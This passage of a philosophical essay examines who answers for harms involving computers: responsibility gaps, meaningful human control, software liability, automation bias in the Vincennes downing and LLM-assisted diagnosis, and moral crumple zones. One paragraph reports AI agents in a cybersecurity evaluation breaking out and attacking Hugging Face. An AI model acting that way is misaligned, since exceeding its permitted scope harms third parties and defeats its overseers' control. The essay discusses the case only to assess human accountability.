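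People have more room for excuses when the facts are clear but their duties are not. Noorman describes a case in Italy, where students uploaded a YouTube video of four of them assaulting a disabled person. Google took it down two months later at the request of the police. A judge convicted three Google executives of violating data protection law, though an appeal court later acquitted them. Critics of the conviction said that a platform could not realistically approve every upload, while others thought it immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage done by a business it profited from. Everybody knew that users might upload something cruel, but people disagreed about how much a platform had to do to prevent it. An executive who guessed wrong before any convention existed is less blameworthy than one who ignores a settled rule.

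### Matthias's responsibility gap

The excuses so far depend on particular facts about a program and the people who made it. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave a more general argument in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, claims that learning machines create harms for which we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible:

1. We can hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and this requires that she can predict its behaviour.
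2. A learning machine changes as it operates, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. Therefore, we cannot hold either of them morally responsible or liable for what it does.
4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
5. Therefore, we face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The first premise fits how we treat ordinary machines. An operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as its manual describes, but not if it explodes without warning or its brakes fail. Matthias thinks a learning machine has no such manual, because it develops its own rules as it runs.

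Nobody can predict every action of a learning machine, but responsibility seldom requires this. A teacher who takes thirty children to the beach cannot predict which of them will wander into the water, and she is still responsible for watching them. If manufacturers can foresee the kind of harm their machine may do, they can limit what it can do, monitor it or decide not to sell it. Matthias's argument therefore works only for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected. Such harms may exist, just as some drugs have side effects that no sensible trial would have found, but they leave a much smaller gap in responsibility than the one Matthias describes.

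Unpredictability is an even weaker reason to rule out liability, because strict liability doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted the harm. The law could treat the owner of a learning machine like the owner of a circus tiger.

Matthias now seems to think that power is a large part of the problem. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a reasonable complaint, but it fits awkwardly with his original argument, because if companies are ignoring rules they could follow, there is somebody to blame.

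Other philosophers deny that there is a new gap. Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that our ways of holding others responsible are varied and flexible enough to cover new technologies, including the machines themselves. His argument helps if the aim is to correct a machine's behaviour, but it does less for a victim who wants someone to feel guilty and make amends. In "Responsibility Gaps and Technology: Old Wine in New Bottles?" (2025), Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon trace the dispute to an older one about what responsibility is, and in particular how much attitudes such as resentment matter. They conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. If so, engineers can't settle the matter by making machines more predictable.

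### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask how to build systems that avoid a responsibility gap. Noorman reports their two conditions for "meaningful human control", which apply to the whole system of people, machines and organisations.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Suppose a farmer wants an alarm when a wolf approaches, and developers train a model to tell wolves from huskies. If all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow and all the huskies stand in towns, the model may learn to recognise snow. It will then mistake a wolf in a town for a husky. The system fails the tracking condition because it responds to snow rather than to the wolf the farmer wants to be warned about.

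The tracing condition requires that we can trace an outcome back to earlier human decisions. A drunk driver who causes a serious accident may be too incapacitated at that moment to meet the conditions for responsibility, but was sober when the drinking began. Similarly, a developer who can't control a machine today may have been able to decide last year whether to release it. At least one person must also understand the system and the moral stakes well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does.

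Tracing is a good answer to anyone who looks only at the moment of the accident, but we still have to ask what people could have foreseen earlier. We blame the drunk driver because everyone knows how alcohol affects driving. If a stranger had secretly put alcohol in the driver's lemonade, we could trace the history just as easily, but the driver would have an excuse. Tracing also gives us a standard for designing systems, and some existing systems will fail it. When one does, the next question is who put it into use when nobody understood it well enough to answer for it.

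A recent lawsuit, which is not one of Noorman's examples, concerns this kind of foresight. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI predicted that the agents would attack that particular company. On the view defended here, that would not be a sufficient excuse if the staff had reason to expect that agents skilled at breaking into computers might break out of a test. Their responsibility depends on what earlier tests had revealed, how well they had contained the agents and who approved the arrangement. Even if California wins, the verdict will concern the company's liability, and further evidence will be needed to show which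 individuals were to blame.

### Owning software without answering for it

Some software companies can avoid liability without claiming that the harm was unforeseeable, because their licences disclaim it. The clearest example is the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, an American model law that Maryland and Virginia adopted. According to the business magazine CFO, it let producers escape liability for damage from defects they knew about when they shipped the software. It also let them prevent customers from openly criticising the product. The law thus allowed companies to avoid liability even when they hid a known defect, which is when the moral case for holding them liable is strongest.

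US law remains lenient in some respects. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, explains that people who lose money because of a developer's faulty code usually cannot recover it under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Companies can also use their property rights to keep outsiders from finding the faults. Cooper and colleagues note that some refuse independent audits of their systems on trade secret grounds.

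Nissenbaum proposed that the industry adopt an explicit standard of care for producing software, which would give investigators something to measure a developer's conduct against. She also proposed making producers strictly liable for the harm their software causes. Cooper and colleagues still favour strict liability for a range of harms that many hands produce. It moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives that party a reason to take extraordinary care.

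David accepts the standard of care but considers strict liability unjust for software, and would rely instead on code that anyone can inspect, sensible licences and standards that developers impose on themselves. Open code does make faults easier to find, and it would be harsh to bankrupt a volunteer over a program she gave away, so this is a good argument for exempting volunteers. It is less convincing for a large company that sells its software, keeps the code secret and could set itself a low standard.

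The European Union takes roughly this position. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and as adopted it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove fault, and a manufacturer can't use a licence to avoid liability. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, so a business that only loses money because of a bug can't claim under it.

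The directive also keeps a version of the excuse this section began with. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, not merely that its own programmers were unaware of it.

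## Automation bias and lost discretion: what the person at the machine can answer for

The person who uses a system has to decide how far to trust it. A doctor who accepts a computer's wrong diagnosis has contributed to any harm that results, even if the people who built the program contributed more. Whether she has an excuse depends on what she could have noticed and whether she was free to act on it.

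### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias usually means relying too much on an automated system. Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the term more broadly, for a tendency to rely on such systems either too much or too little. Noorman's example of too little reliance is the Therac-25 operator who had learned to ignore error messages, which is not automation bias under the usual definition.

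Noorman cites a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which gives the two faults separate names and adds a third:

- Misuse: people rely on automation when they shouldn't.
- Disuse: people ignore or switch off automation that would help them, often because it has given too many false alarms.
- Abuse: designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who will have to work with the result.

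Noorman's definition combines misuse and disuse but leaves out abuse. The omission matters because misuse and disuse are faults of users, while abuse is a fault of the people who design and buy systems. Suppose a hospital installs an alarm that sounds two hundred times a night, and the nurses stop listening. This is disuse by the nurses and abuse by the hospital, but someone who knew only Noorman's definition would recognize only the nurses' fault.

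Psychologists also divide over-reliance into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because no warning light came on. In an error of commission, a person does the wrong thing by following a mistaken alert or instruction, as when a pilot responds to a false warning by shutting down a healthy engine without checking the other instruments. The second is often harder to excuse, because the warning gave the pilot something specific to check.

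### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that could track many aircraft at once. Noorman, following Chris Hables Gray, uses the case to illustrate overconfidence in automation. In this account, two nearby warships correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not dispute the Vincennes' identification, because their captains thought Aegis gave the Vincennes' crew information that their own ships lacked.

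The official record supports only part of this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that one of the two ships, the Elmer Montgomery, never had the plane on its radar. Two crew members on the other ship, the Sides, recognised the flight as civilian and said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

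David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, gave his own version in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. He had accepted the Vincennes' report that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, but he judged it harmless because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals. When he heard that Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes intended to shoot, he reviewed his reasons. Then he thought of the Vincennes' Aegis system and intelligence team, and concluded that Rogers "must know something I don't know". But a data link was giving the two captains virtually the same picture.

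Carlson's silence is a fairly good example of automation bias, though he was deferring to the intelligence team as well as to the machine. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, is another. The investigation lists his confidence in Aegis and in Rogers among his reasons for agreeing to the attack. He had no live data with which to check either.

The ship's nickname is weaker evidence. Noorman quotes an officer of the Sides who said they called the Vincennes "Robocruiser" because she always seemed to have a better picture. But Carlson wrote that the name referred to the ship's aggressive behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Cox (2018) gives both explanations in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy.

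On the Vincennes itself, the crew's reports differed from the data in their own system:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s had used |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

The military code probably came from a military plane on the ground. According to the US Department of Defense, an operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the device that reads identification signals set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. He trusted a reading from the wrong aircraft, which makes this an error of commission, but the design contributed to it because the device did not follow the aircraft he had selected. The investigators recommended finding a way to make it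 do so.

The mistake about altitude is stranger, because the console of the man who kept announcing the descent would have shown the plane climbing. The investigators thought he had become convinced he was watching an attack and, under stress, unconsciously made the data fit. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without glancing at his own console. He explained afterwards that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them." His mistake was to trust his colleagues over the machine. The investigators suggested that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

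Cox gives a different explanation. Each aircraft had a track number, and the airliner's changed from 4474 to 4131 when the computer matched the Vincennes' track with that of the Sides. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots. The official timeline records that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch, and that it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, which fits Cox's account. The mix-up can't easily account for every false report, since the man announcing the descent did so several times. But if Cox is right about Rogers's question, the people who let the computer reuse a number so quickly also contributed to the disaster.

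Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. This partly excuses him for not checking the altitude himself. The adviser has less of an excuse, because his main job was to assess threats from the air and he needed only to look at the console in front of him. Carlson takes some responsibility for not speaking up. That seems fair, though he had very little time and did not yet know that his own crew had recognised the flight.

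### Doctors and faulty advice

Unlike an investigation of one disaster, an experiment can show how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It included 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, some of it on how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

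Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors given faulty advice did about 28 points worse on those cases.

The trial doesn't show that all of this was automation bias. The control group had correct advice on every case, so a doctor who ignored a planted error and then made her own mistake would also have lowered her group's score. To tell such mistakes from automation bias, we need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

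Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with the AI's help.

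In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Doctors also made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in more than a third of the cases where they had started out wrong.

These figures rest on few cases, and nobody assigned the convincing sources at random, so doctors already inclined to believe the system may have read its sources more generously. Still, the results suggest that doctors respond to what looks like evidence rather than simply obeying the machine, which usually helps them but sometimes misleads them. Other kinds of explanation may not protect them either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations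 made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Does a known bias excuse the user?

A bias isn't an excuse merely because it is common. Most drivers sometimes speed, and we still blame the one who hits a child. We excuse people for errors they could not reasonably have avoided. A doctor in the second study who reads a source carefully and is misled by it has taken reasonable care, but one who sees a footnote and assumes it must be relevant has not.

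Someone who knows that she tends to over-rely on machines should also take precautions, just as a driver who gets sleepy on long journeys should plan to stop. She might write down her own diagnosis before looking at the computer's. But there are limits to what she can do. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been taught to be critical, and the faulty advice still seems to have hurt their performance. (The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.)

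The doctor can't tell which of today's recommendations are wrong, but her hospital can find out roughly how many will be wrong and how many of those its doctors will catch. If it then allows her four minutes per patient, it has decided to accept the errors that a doctor will miss in that time. This is abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it partly excuses her. But a manager's fault doesn't cancel hers if she had time to check and didn't bother.

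The Vincennes case was similar. Rogers followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct on the ship but recommended redesigning the displays to make crucial information easier to find. Some of the responsibility may lie higher up. According to Cox, the Secretary of Defense approved sending an Aegis cruiser into the confined waters of the Gulf over the objection of the head of the Navy.

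### Lost discretion

Computing can affect Noorman's third condition, freedom to act, because a person may see that a machine is wrong and be unable to do anything about it. Noorman's main example comes from Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who described in 2002 how computers had changed public administration. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have some discretion in applying the rules. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning if he was rushing to a hospital, whereas a speed camera treats every driver alike. In many countries computers now also make most of the decisions about student loans, benefits and tax returns.

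Bovens and Zouridis argue that responsibility for these decisions has moved from "street-level" bureaucrats to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn laws into programs. Noorman adds that the officials citizens still meet often have little opportunity to question or change a decision. If a program denies a widow her benefit and the clerk can't override it, the clerk isn't to blame for the denial. But she can still tell the widow how to appeal and tell her manager that the program seems to be making a mistake, and she is responsible if she does neither.

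So automation usually moves responsibility, and an investigator should follow it to the people who wrote the rules into the program. One thing does get lost on the way. The clerk used to consider this particular widow, while the system-level officials consider only types of applicant, and perhaps none of them imagined a case like hers. It is tempting to conclude that nobody is responsible for the result. But somebody decided that no human being needed to look at unusual cases, and anyone who has worked with the public knows that unusual cases turn up. (Discretion has its own dangers, of course. The officer who lets a worried father off with a warning may also let off his friends.)

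Some technologies take away choices on purpose. An alcohol lock makes a driver pass a breath test before the car will start, which leaves her hardly any choice about driving drunk. Noorman reports critics' objections that enforcing good behaviour this way is undemocratic, threatens human dignity and deprives people of the chance to act morally, because moral action must be free.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology, replies that laws, norms and many ordinary objects already limit what we can do. He adds that technology shapes our actions without determining them. Some drivers got around early versions of the lock by keeping an air pump in the car.

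The air pump shows that the lock doesn't abolish choice. If anything, a driver who uses one is more blameworthy than an ordinary drunk driver, because she had to plan it. But the clerk has no equivalent of the air pump, and even if she could get around the program, she might lose her job for trying. A technology can leave a person's actions undetermined and still give every alternative such serious consequences that we should excuse her for not taking it.

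Technology can also influence people in subtler ways that they may not notice. Noorman reports Karen Yeung's argument that companies can use continuously updated data about people to nudge them towards whatever the companies want. Some websites also trick customers into buying insurance they didn't intend to buy. Unlike a driver who knows that the lock is there, a customer who doesn't notice the trick has no reason to resist it, so her excuse rests as much on her ignorance as on her lack of freedom.

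### Blaming the machine and blaming the operator

When a system fails, people may wrongly blame the computer, as in Nissenbaum's third barrier. Her comparison with the bullet in a murder shows that being closest to the harm doesn't make something the right object of blame. For the same reason, it is a mistake to blame a person just because they were closest.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who run it. She argues that the press and the public tend to blame accidents on the nearest pilot or maintenance worker, even one who had very little control, and to overlook decision-makers higher up.

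An organisation can even create a crumple zone in advance. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist approve four hundred computer readings in a shift. She can't examine that many properly, but she signs every one, and if a patient sues, the hospital can point to her signature.

Elish's idea applies only to people with little control, so it doesn't cover every operator who gets the blame. The adviser on the Vincennes is a borderline case. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation had traced the misreadings to the sailors' combat stress. General George Crist, one of the senior officers who reviewed the findings, sent the adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for not checking what he told Rogers. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. The letter had some basis, since the adviser had the correct altitude in front of him. But it would have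 been unfair to treat him as the only person who failed, because the displays were poor and Rogers had also given him the distracting job of talking to other ships by radio.

### Who decides who must answer?

Noorman's entry also considers responsibility as a practice, meaning the ways people tell each other what they expect and hold each other to account. We expect a robotics company to build in safeguards, and if it doesn't, we may hold it liable. These practices change when new technologies arrive, and people negotiate over the changes.

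Noorman developed the idea in "Responsibility Practices and Unmanned Military Technologies", which appeared online in 2013. The article argues that whether we consider people responsible for what military robots do will result from negotiations among those involved. It also examines how the arrival of drones reopened such negotiations in the US armed forces. In "Negotiating Autonomy and Responsibility in Military Robots" (2014), Noorman and Deborah Johnson add that discussions of these robots often treat their autonomy as a black box, and that the questions about responsibility change once we look at how engineers understand and build it. Noorman returned to the theme in a 2019 talk, *AI and responsibility*, subtitled "the practice approach".

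This is a useful answer to people who think that more autonomous machines must leave nobody responsible. An air force can refuse to use a drone, however autonomous, until it has settled who checks the target, who may call off the strike and who will answer for a mistake.

But "whether we consider people responsible" is not the same as whether they are responsible. Generals and manufacturers have more say in these negotiations than the sergeant who watches the screen, and they might agree that the sergeant will answer for everything. If responsibility were whatever the parties agreed on, we could not object. Yet Noorman describes moral crumple zones as cases where responsibility falls on the wrong people, which makes sense only if some standard exists apart from the practice of assigning responsibility.

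The three conditions can provide it. Negotiation can create duties, so if the rules make the sergeant responsible for checking the target and she doesn't check, she is at fault. But no agreement can make her know what the camera didn't show, or give her the power to stop a missile she had no means of stopping. Blaming her anyway is unjust, even if she signed the agreement.

A practice can also be unjust because of who takes part in it. Cooper and colleagues follow Bovens in treating accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, which can demand explanations and pass judgment. They argue that people who have suffered a harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. The only formal parties to the investigation of Flight 655 were four American officers: the commander of the task force, the captain of the Vincennes and two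 of his subordinates. The published report omitted that the ship had entered Iranian waters, and the investigators recommended no discipline for anyone. Even if the investigators judged every officer correctly, the passengers' families could reasonably complain that nobody had to answer to them.
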